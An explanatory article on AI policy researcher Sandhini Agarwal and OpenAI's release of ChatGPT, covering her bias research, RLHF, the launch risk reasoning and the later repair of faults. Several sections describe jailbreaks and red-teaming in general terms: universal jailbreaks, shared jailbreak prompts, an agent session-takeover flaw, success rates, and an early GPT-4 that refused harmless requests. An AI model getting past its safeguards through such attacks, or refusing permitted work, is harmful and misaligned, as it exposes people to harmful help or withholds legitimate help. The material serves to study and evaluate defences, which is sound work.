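# Sandhini Agarwal on the release of ChatGPT and learning from its use

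## Agarwal, the 2023 interview and the surprise at ChatGPT's reception

Sandhini Agarwal is an AI policy researcher who was working at OpenAI when the company released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, meaning that it was opening the system to the public mainly to collect feedback before treating it as a finished product. About a million people tried it in the first five days. Three months after the release, Agarwal and three colleagues told MIT Technology Review how they had built and launched it, in an interview published by Will Douglas Heaven as *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023). Agarwal mostly discusses risk, explaining why the team thought the model was safe enough to release and what it did once users began finding faults.

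### Her work before ChatGPT

Agarwal joined OpenAI in January 2020, according to The Org's *Sandhini Agarwal*, an undated profile on a website of company staff charts. She had studied symbolic systems and philosophy at Stanford, and at OpenAI she worked on the Deployment Planning team, which planned how to release models responsibly. The profile also credits her with developing the company's first content filter, software that flags or blocks unsafe text. The profile is the only source for that claim, but her research is easier to confirm because her name is on OpenAI's papers.

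The earliest of them introduced GPT-3, a large language model, which is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that Agarwal "conducted the fairness and representation analysis". In one test, the researchers gave GPT-3 unfinished sentences such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. A male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. The researchers then averaged the logarithm of the ratio P(female) / P(male) over all the occupations, so that zero would mean no overall lean. The average was −1.11. It fell to −2.14 when they added "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", and was −1.15 with "incompetent". If the logarithms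 are natural ones, a male word was typically about three times as likely as a female word in the original sentences, and more than eight times as likely when "competent" was added.

The team ran similar tests for race and religion. In five of the seven models, which were GPT-3 and smaller versions of it, the words produced around "Black" had the most negative tone. Brown and colleagues warned that their prompts forced the models to write about race, and that text about slavery, for example, would lower the score whatever the writer's attitude. They called the whole analysis preliminary.

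A year later Agarwal was first author of a paper on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Users write a list of categories in ordinary words, and CLIP assigns each picture to the closest one. In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues gave the model 10,000 photographs of faces and a list of demographic labels, plus "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in a non-human category. The rate was about 14% for photographs of Black people and under 8% for every other racial group. CLIP also often put people under 20 in the degrading categories, but did so much less after the researchers added the label "child".

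That last result matters most for what came later. The model had not changed, but a small choice about the wording of a list, which any user might make, altered how much harm the system did. An accuracy score on a standard test would not have shown this. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that calling the more accurate model "better" is wrong and possibly dangerous, and that developers also have to consider where people will use a model and who those people are. They also observed that general-purpose models can have many abilities that people discover only by testing for them.

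### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but that is different from doing what a user asks. To address this, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and named the result InstructGPT. Agarwal is one of the paper's 20 authors, though not one of the nine marked as primary. Schulman and Leike, who joined her in the interview, are also authors.

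The method has three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. This took 33,000 prompts.
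3. The language model answers further prompts, here 31,000 of them. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores rise.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps as the model improves. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two standard tests of social bias, so the problem Agarwal had measured in 2020 was still there. They also acknowledged that the model mostly reflected the preferences of their contractors and of OpenAI's own researchers.

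OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT. The main difference, according to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), was the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with a model's suggestions to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue, and then repeated the ranking and reinforcement steps several times. The post illustrates the effect by comparing the two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506 and then offered to pretend he had made the trip.

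The other difference was that anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page, whereas OpenAI had sold its earlier models to software developers through an API, the interface for building a model into other programs. Schulman told Heaven that the models' raw abilities did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, and Leike said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

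Agarwal also commented on why ChatGPT often began its replies with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Leike said that nobody had put the line in deliberately and that the human raters had ranked it highly. Agarwal agreed, adding that the raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but also came to reward things they considered good practice, like not pretending to be something you are not. RLHF had thus picked up a preference that its designers had not specified. OpenAI was more critical in the launch post, where it listed overuse of the phrase as a fault and blamed biases in the training data and over-optimisation, meaning that training had pushed the model too hard towards what the reward model scored well.

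The interview is imprecise about which model InstructGPT was built on. Heaven describes InstructGPT as a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, the updated family of models that followed GPT-3, and Fedus says that ChatGPT and InstructGPT started from the same language model. But Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, while OpenAI built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. People at the company probably kept using the older name for newer models of the same type. VentureBeat's launch-day report, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, quotes a description of another new OpenAI model, davinci-003, as one that "builds on InstructGPT", and Fedus may have had a model like that in mind. The line of descent he describes is real, but it includes one more generation of models than the interview suggests.

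### Four insiders, three months on

Heaven spoke to Agarwal, who worked on policy; John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI; Jan Leike, who led its alignment team, which worked on making AI do what its users want; and Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT. The other three have since left OpenAI. Leike joined the rival developer Anthropic in 2024. Schulman joined Anthropic the same year, then moved to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Fedus left in 2025 to co-found Periodic Labs, which applies AI to materials science.

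All four interviewees were discussing their own employer's most successful product, just after OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft. The article quotes no outside critic. Heaven edited the answers for length and clarity and joined them with passages of his own, so a reader cannot tell what each person was responding to or what he cut. At one point Agarwal seems to answer Leike directly, which suggests that at least some of them were talking in front of each other. These limits don't make the account unreliable on matters of fact, since three months is too short a time to forget a launch, but ChatGPT's success may have coloured the interviewees' memory of what they had expected. Documents from November 2022 are better evidence of their foresight than their own later descriptions of it, though there is less reason to doubt them when they admit a mistake.

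The mistake OpenAI's staff admit most readily is misjudging how popular ChatGPT would be. Agarwal called the amount of use it got "definitely a surprise for all of us". She explained that the staff spend so much time on the models that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world".

Her colleagues' answers differ slightly from hers. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not one this large. Fedus thought the odds were against any general-purpose chatbot because so many had failed, but a private beta (a trial with a limited group before launch) had given him confidence that people might enjoy this one. Leike said that the team did not understand what was driving ChatGPT's spread and that he would love to know.

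These answers show that the team was surprised by the scale of ChatGPT's popularity. Its members had reason to think that people would like ChatGPT, and people did, but a private beta could not show how many of them would post screenshots for their friends. Agarwal's point about familiarity helps explain why insiders guessed low, since they had been working with similar models for two years. It does less to explain why the public reacted so strongly to technology that any developer could already have bought. Schulman's answer, that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable, explains that better.

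OpenAI had figures on how people used its models, but they came from people who had signed up for a developer's tool, who are a poor guide to what everyone else will do with a free web page. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers had typed into the company's test page for developers and found that 45.6% were requests for some kind of writing and only 8.4% were chat.

The Atlantic reported, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, that according to one employee, some of the staff who knew about the launch ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached one million users within five days. The account of the pool comes from a single unnamed source, but it fits what all four interviewees said. The Atlantic also reported that many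 employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. "Low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and people printed it on laptop stickers.

CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users, after reaching 900 million a week in late February, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion that September. Nobody in the betting pool was trying to predict these later totals, which also cover a much larger range of products, so the guesses can be checked only against the first week's figures.

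### Demand and faults

By Agarwal's account, OpenAI misjudged how many people would use ChatGPT but broadly anticipated the problems they would find. She told Heaven that the product's sudden popularity had made "a lot of issues that we knew existed" critical, and that the team had not completely missed jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training.

Documents from the time partly support her account. In the launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, responded to harmful instructions and showed bias. It also asked users to report problems "that we are not already aware of", so it did not believe its list was complete.

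Schulman conceded more than Agarwal did. He said he had underestimated how far people would probe ChatGPT's politics and care about what they found, and that better decisions in collecting the training data might have reduced the problem. OpenAI knew that the model was biased, and Agarwal had been measuring bias in its models since 2020, but Schulman had misjudged which biases the public would look for.

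The two kinds of prediction are also harder to separate than her answer implies, because the number of users determines how much damage a known fault does. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong. If a hundred thousand people have one conversation each, about ten will go badly. With a million people, about a hundred will, and users will share screenshots of some of them. Agarwal and colleagues had argued in 2021 that whether a model is fit for release depends on who uses it and in what setting. By that standard, judging ChatGPT's risks included forecasting its audience, which OpenAI got wrong.

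## Deciding that ChatGPT was ready to release

Agarwal explained to Heaven why the team thought ChatGPT was fit for the public. Her reasoning depends on a comparison with GPT-3.5, the family of models from which OpenAI had built it, and has four steps:

1. People outside OpenAI were already using GPT-3.5, and "we know that it's already safe enough".
2. ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs in testing, but GPT-3.5 produced all of the same kinds.
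3. Training on human preferences had taught ChatGPT to refuse a lot of requests.
4. OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a research preview, and for that purpose the risk "felt fine".

The argument is that if people can already get a harmful answer from one model, a second model that gives the same answer less often adds little risk. This is sensible as long as roughly the same people use both models in roughly the same way.

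The argument depends mostly on the first step, and Agarwal did not say how OpenAI knew that GPT-3.5 was safe enough. Presumably the company had watched developers use the model for months and seen nothing that made it want to withdraw it. That is real evidence, but only about the model as developers used it. The second step covers only the faults that testers found, and it compares the kinds of faults rather than how often each occurred.

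On the third step, Agarwal said that ChatGPT "just automatically learned refusal behavior". Since the raters also rewarded good practice that was not among their criteria, a model trained this way may behave better than its designers specified. But the designers can't predict from the criteria what it will refuse, so they have to test it. The fourth step, the "research preview" label, warned users to expect faults but did not limit who could use the system.

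### The checks before launch

Heaven writes that OpenAI did nothing different to prepare ChatGPT because the team felt that the bar it had set for earlier models was high enough. Leike said, however, that there was some additional red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave to find its faults before others do. "Everybody at OpenAI" sat down and tried to break the model, and outside groups did the same. Trusted users also had early access and gave feedback.

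Schulman said that OpenAI had been beta-testing earlier versions for a few months and that the testers liked the product. His team's biggest concern was factuality, because the model tended to make things up. They decided that ChatGPT would be "good to go" if it was better than InstructGPT and other available models on factuality and other aspects of safety. It seemed a bit more factual and safe in what he called "our limited evaluations", so they went ahead.

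Schulman's test is stricter than Agarwal's second step, since it required an improvement and not just no new kinds of fault. But the improvement he described was small and the tests were limited, and without the figures nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it was more than chance. Neither the interview nor the launch post includes the number of testers, the names of the outside groups, the results, or the score that would have delayed the release. In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", again without figures. That sounds stronger than Schulman's "a bit", though he was comparing ChatGPT with other models, some of which OpenAI had also trained with RLHF.

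*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Agarwal and Leike wrote with six others, had described OpenAI's usual release process eight months earlier. The five practices it lists correspond roughly to what OpenAI did with ChatGPT, as follows.

| Practice in the March 2022 post | What OpenAI described for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Analyse risks before release, using safety evaluations and red-teaming | Staff and outside groups tried to break the model, and the team ran limited evaluations |
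| Start with a small group of users | Trusted users had early access, after which OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public |
| Run pilots of new uses and study the results | Beta testers tried earlier versions for a few months |
| Control and monitor usage, for example by reviewing customers' plans and limiting how much they can use | A filter warned about or blocked some unsafe content, and users could report bad answers |
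| Review incidents and major releases afterwards | The team went through the worst examples that users had found |

OpenAI did something under every heading in the table, but its actions match the middle rows less closely. The post was about access through the API, and its authors said in a footnote that the lessons were most relevant to companies releasing models that way, though they expected some to apply to a developer's own products. Someone building a tutoring program with the API can describe it to OpenAI for review, but someone who opens a free chatbot has no plan to submit and may use it for both homework and medical questions.

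The biggest difference is how quickly access widened. OpenAI wrote in the 2022 post that its approach let it learn about safety "at small scale" before larger launches. It had opened the API to developers and researchers in June 2020 and kept a waiting list for well over a year, until it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. ChatGPT went directly from a private beta to the general public.

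OpenAI had also warned in the post that existing benchmarks often didn't reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some measured something narrow, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped very different problems together as "toxicity". The company was developing better tests, but Schulman did not say whether his team used them on ChatGPT.

### Faults per answer and faults in total

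A safer model can still produce more bad answers if enough people use it. Suppose 100,000 people each send ten prompts to an older model that gives two bad answers in every 1,000. They receive 2,000 bad answers in total. If a million people each send ten prompts to a newer model with half that error rate, they receive 10,000. The user figures are reported ones, with the 100,000 taken from the staff betting pool and the million from ChatGPT's first five days. The other numbers are invented.

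The total number of bad answers is the number of users, times the prompts each one sends, times the share of answers that are bad. If there are ten times as many users, the error rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the total the same. Schulman's test compared only the error rates.

A larger total of bad answers isn't in itself a reason to withhold a model, because the number of good answers grows too. In the example, users of the newer model get slightly more than ten times as many good answers, and each user is less likely to get a bad one. But the total matters to the staff who deal with the faults and to people who never chose to use the model, such as someone it falsely accuses of a crime.

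Agarwal's comparison with GPT-3.5 works fairly well for deliberate misuse, since a determined spammer could already have signed up for the API, but less well for people who are misled by accident. Developers had reason to know that language models make things up, and could test one before putting it in front of customers. Someone trying a chatbot for the first time had less reason to doubt a fluent answer, so developers' experience was a poor guide to the problem that worried Schulman most. Red-teaming would not reveal much about it either, because people trying to break a model are already looking for its mistakes. OpenAI seems to have recognised this gap, since it said in its launch post that it particularly wanted reports of harmful outputs in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions".

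The best defense of the team is that the same basic models had been available for almost a year, as Leike told Heaven, and that OpenAI did not expect wide use. "Almost a year" is probably the upper limit, because the model underlying ChatGPT finished training only in early 2022. But anyone in a supported country could sign up for the API during that time, so GPT-3.5 had already been used outside the lab. If ChatGPT had attracted 100,000 users, at the example's lower error rate they would have received 1,000 bad answers, half as many as the older model gave the same number of people. Given the use that staff expected, the decision was reasonable.

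The weakness of this reply is that the forecast was a guess, and none of the four interviewees described a plan for what to do if it was wrong. OpenAI could have relied less on the guess by capping the number of users and raising the cap as evidence came in, much as it had with the API. A cap would have reduced the public feedback the preview was meant to gather, but it would also have kept the audience close to the size the team had in mind when it judged the risk acceptable.

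### What safety staff knew

The Atlantic's report that some of OpenAI's safety staff did not realise ChatGPT had launched comes from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's November 2023 article, "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI". They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. In the passage Willison quotes, Hao and Warzel don't say who told them about the safety staff. They wrote the article just after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, when employees had strong views about whether the company was moving too fast.

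It is easy to read too much into the report, because Hao and Warzel were describing employees who were not directly involved in the launch. Some people with safety responsibilities clearly were involved. In the launch post, OpenAI thanked both Agarwal and Leike, who led the alignment team. Employees who did not know that ChatGPT had gone live could also still have had a chance to test it.

Even so, the report is hard to reconcile with Leike's remark that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break the model, if he meant it literally. He may have been speaking loosely, or people may have tested ChatGPT without knowing when it would launch. If The Atlantic is right, OpenAI treated the release as routine, which fits Agarwal's statement that the team did not see the model as "a completely new risk". In that case, some of the people best placed to help with unexpected problems may have learned about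 the launch when the public did.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

OpenAI took much longer to release its next major model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after six months of safety research, risk assessment and revisions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes this work, including the model's risks and the company's attempts to reduce them. When ChatGPT came out, OpenAI already had a stronger model that it was holding back for testing. The company evidently treated a model with new abilities differently from a new way of using an old one. The work on GPT-4 began before ChatGPT's launch, so the extra care can't have been only a reaction to what happened afterwards.

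More than 50 outside experts, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, law and healthcare, tested early versions of GPT-4 and later ones to which OpenAI had added protections. A preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, indicated that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts favoured people with a lot of formal education and ties to English-speaking Western countries. In November 2026 the company agreed to let staff from four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside, though researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was much narrower than Altman had promised.

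OpenAI also changed how it taught the model to refuse. By Agarwal's account, ChatGPT's refusals had simply emerged from the raters' preferences. After RLHF, GPT-4 still behaved badly on some prompts for which the raters' instructions had been too vague, and an early version also refused harmless requests. So OpenAI wrote explicit rubrics and had a copy of GPT-4 use them to grade the model's answers. A rubric might sort answers into proper refusals, evasive refusals, disallowed content and safe replies. The grades served as an additional reward in training for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones.

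The system card includes the kind of results that OpenAI had not published for ChatGPT. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and on a standard set of prompts it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. By the arithmetic above, an 82% reduction would offset about a five-and-a-half-fold increase in such requests, but not a tenfold one. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it did not say what score would have led it to hold GPT-4 back.

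OpenAI also considered how releasing GPT-4 would affect its competitors. It asked expert forecasters what would reduce the danger of AI companies racing each other and cutting corners on safety, and they suggested delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicising it more quietly. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. It wrote that it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet launch may not help much when the new abilities are easy to use. It did not name those deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious example.

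Agarwal's own concern about GPT-4 was over-reliance, meaning that people trust a model more than they should. She said in Fast Company's *OpenAI unveils new GPT-4 language model that allows ChatGPT to ‘see’* that if a model is right 80% of the time on some task, people may assume it is probably right and trust it where they shouldn't. Someone who stops checking its answers will then accept one wrong answer in five, even though they would catch most of the mistakes of a worse model if they checked every answer. OpenAI made the same point in the system card, adding that over-reliance probably grows with a model's "capability and reach". If so, a model that is slightly more factual than its predecessor can still mislead more people, and the test that Schulman described for ChatGPT would not have detected this.

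## Finding and repairing faults after launch

Agarwal told Heaven that in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, staff looked at "some of the most terrible examples that people had found", assessed each one and discussed how to fix it. Some had spread on Twitter, while others came from people who contacted OpenAI privately. Heaven mentions songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. When the team found a jailbreak, it added the prompt to its training and testing data, and Agarwal said everything the team saw would feed into a future model.

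OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in its first three months, so users didn't have to wait years for repairs. But training takes time, so a known jailbreak could keep working until the next update unless a filter caught it.

Starting with the worst examples makes sense for a small team with millions of users, but it finds the faults that people notice and want to share, such as an offensive song. A student who believes a wrong date in a homework answer has no reason to report it. Schulman's team had worried most about invented facts before launch, and this approach would miss many of them.

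Agarwal didn't explain how the team decided which examples mattered most, and her phrase "kind of assessed each of them" suggests it had no formal scale. The industry is now trying to agree on one. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, proposed a scale in November 2026. It would grade jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, much as security teams score the severity of software flaws. An offensive song would presumably score low on such a scale, even if many people had shared it.

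### Adversarial training and fair tests

OpenAI looked for jailbreaks itself as well as relying on the public to find them. Heaven describes adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another by writing text intended to make it break its rules. The researchers add the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping that it will learn to ignore them. A chatbot can try far more prompts than a human tester, but it will miss any kind of attack that it doesn't generate.

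OpenAI still uses automated attacks, on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, it ran an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work across a whole range of harmful requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100 chip, a standard AI processor.

A jailbreak that OpenAI has used for training is no longer a fair test, because the model may have learned to recognise that prompt without getting better at resisting others. Suppose OpenAI collects 100 jailbreaks, trains on 80 and keeps back 20. The new model resists 78 of the 80, but only 9 of the 20. Its score across all 100 is 87%, but the best estimate of its resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks of this type is 45%, its score on the 20 that were kept back.

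Agarwal said that jailbreaks went into both training and testing data, but she did not say whether the team kept the two sets separate. It probably did, since that is standard practice in machine learning. Keeping them separate is hard, though, because people copy and adapt each other's jailbreaks, so a prompt in the test set may be a slight rewording of one in the training set.

Even a properly separated test can exaggerate progress. The jailbreaks that OpenAI collected after launch had already worked on ChatGPT, so the old model would fail nearly all of them and almost any change would look like an improvement. To learn whether a new model is harder to break, testers have to try new attacks on it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new automated attacks.

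Rerunning old tests is useful because repaired faults can return. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 and described the results in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of one set of hazardous requests, though previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the filters on had refused them all throughout. The new version's result shows that OpenAI repaired the reported fault, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of requests because it comes from the same task.

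A developer can also overdo the repairs. A model that refused every request could not be jailbroken, but it would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for this by combining how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in both respects.

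### "Quite easy" and "convoluted"

"We know the model is still very biased", Agarwal told Heaven. She said ChatGPT was very good at refusing bad requests, but that "it's also quite easy to write prompts that make it not refuse". Later in the interview she played the problem down, pointing out that users had to try "convoluted methods" to make the model say something bad.

These two statements can both be true. A prompt can be long and strange without taking much skill to write, and once one person has worked out a convoluted method, anyone can paste it in. By April 2023 people were sharing jailbreaks on a public website, and Fortune (2023) reported that some could make chatbots explain how to build weapons. "Quite easy" is therefore the better description of getting past ChatGPT's refusals for someone who wanted a harmful answer.

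Because jailbreaks were "convoluted", ordinary users were unlikely to write one by accident while asking for help with an essay. Jailbreaks were therefore unlikely to expose them to harmful answers, whereas invented facts could mislead them. That is a point in Agarwal's favour, though people could still be harmed by someone else's jailbreak, for example if a thief used ChatGPT to help steal their credit card details.

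Agarwal and Leike stressed that the team had known about jailbreaking before the release. This is a good answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was right to go ahead. If anything, knowing about a fault makes a developer more responsible for the harm it does, because the developer could have delayed the release or limited access. Foresight counts in OpenAI's favour only as far as the company acted on it, for instance by preparing filters and staff. OpenAI did at least have a filter in place.

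A better excuse is that the harm was limited, since a jailbroken ChatGPT in 2022 could probably do little for a criminal that GPT-3.5 could not already do. This excuse gets weaker as models become more capable, which Anthropic found in June 2026. Three days after it released its Fable 5 model on 9 June, the US government barred people who were not US citizens from using it because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, and the model did not return until 1 July, after the problem had been dealt with. Jailbreaks were at least as foreseeable in 2026 as in 2022, but the government did not treat that as a reason to leave the model online.

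### Bias and political slant

Bias is harder to repair one example at a time, because it often shows only across many answers. There is nothing wrong with one story about a male detective, but if 900 out of 1,000 users who ask for a detective story get a man, the model favors men. None of those users can see this from a single story. Agarwal's earlier research had measured bias across many prompts for this reason. A company can learn of such a bias from screenshots on Twitter, but it can't tell from them how common the problem is.

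Political slant is also hard to fix because people disagree about what a good answer would be. Everyone at the company can agree that the model should have refused when a jailbreak works, but people don't agree on how a chatbot should discuss abortion or taxes. If OpenAI asks human raters to choose, the model may pick up the raters' own politics. Schulman, who had underestimated how much people would care about ChatGPT's politics, told Heaven that the team was working on the problem.

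Independent testers have also found the subject awkward. Artificial Analysis left bias and ideological preference out of the first version of its index because the correct response is a matter of judgement, though it plans to cover them later. It started with harms that almost everybody condemns, which is sensible, but it means a model can score well on the index whatever its political bias.

### How well models resist jailbreaks now

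Leike told Heaven he was "very optimistic" that adversarial training could help a lot. He wasn't sure that jailbreaks would ever go away entirely, but he thought OpenAI could make many of them much more difficult.

Some of the best evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test models with the developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what they found that summer. CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites and other software for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

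This was much faster than the repairs Agarwal had described, but the problem was also different. The attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often correct directly. A jailbreak exploits what the model has learned, and training the model to resist one prompt doesn't guarantee that it will resist another.

UK AISI's work was closer to the repair process of 2023. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the protections, UK AISI attacked them again, and the two teams met about once a week. The institute had access that real attackers would not have, including to unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some restrictions removed. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, the enforcement of its rules and the training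 of its filters. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute considered the full system substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice the attacker and ban the account.

UK AISI's findings support both parts of Leike's prediction. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But its experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government noted in its summary of the report that protection still varied between companies.

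Progress has been uneven even within OpenAI. When UK AISI tested the hacking safeguards of GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

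The next models did better. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four leading models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one would cost an attacker more than $14,000. It did find universal jailbreaks for two rival models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of under $300 each. FAR.AI warned that its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and that it had not tried every known attack.

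OpenAI has since worked on the model's own refusals as well as the filters around it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds at 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for requests about biological weapons.

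Those rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent 2.9% chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 24 attempts. In practice, attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once will often fail again, and OpenAI may ban the account before then. Large numbers of attackers can still succeed. In one set of contest figures that Gray Swan publishes, covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, but that was more than 157,000 successes, and about a quarter of the participants had at least one.

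## The case for learning from real use, and its critics

OpenAI defends releasing models with known faults mainly by arguing that it learns things from real use that it can't learn from laboratory tests. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a series of systems, studies how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next. In the interview, Agarwal's colleagues stated this principle more directly than she did. Fedus told Heaven that a process in which "we deploy, get feedback, and refine" could produce the most aligned and capable technology. Schulman said that you can't wait until a system is perfect. Leike said that OpenAI wanted to release and test every better model because the real safety problems were so hard to anticipate, but that developers should still address in advance any they foresee.

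Agarwal mostly described practices such as reviewing the worst examples and adding jailbreaks to the training data. She explained the reasoning for learning from real use most fully in a March 2022 post on misuse, but she wrote it with seven colleagues, so readers can't tell which arguments were hers.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3's users

When OpenAI first gave developers access to GPT-3, it paid particular attention to influence operations, which are organised campaigns to spread misleading content. Its rules and detection systems mainly targeted risks that researchers had predicted, such as misleading political text. By March 2022, OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some wanted spam to promote dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. Agarwal and her co-authors wrote that they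 had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

In a pilot study of longer texts, OpenAI also found that limiting the length of GPT-3's output had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It had set the limits because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

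This is good evidence that OpenAI's early list of risks was incomplete, but weaker evidence that the company had since found most of what was missing. The "hundreds" are only the people it caught, and the post gives no total number of users to compare them with. The post also raises the question of what kinds of incidents the company might still be failing to detect. The pilot involved few customers, so it supports learning from real users but doesn't show that a developer needs millions of them.

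The authors admitted some mistakes. OpenAI had first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and therefore filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than it might have. It had also been slow to deal with some misuse that its policies did not clearly cover. In a footnote, they said they were not recommending their approach for every developer or every possible AI system.

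### What the argument assumes

The case for iterative deployment rests on four premises:

1. Tests before release miss some important faults.
2. Once people are using the model, the developer finds out about those faults.
3. The developer can repair them before they do much more harm.
4. The harm done in the meantime is small, and people can recover from it.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss. ChatGPT's sudden popularity gave more reason to doubt the assumptions that repairs would be timely and harm would be limited. A fault does more harm when more people use the product, but the developer is also more likely to hear about it.

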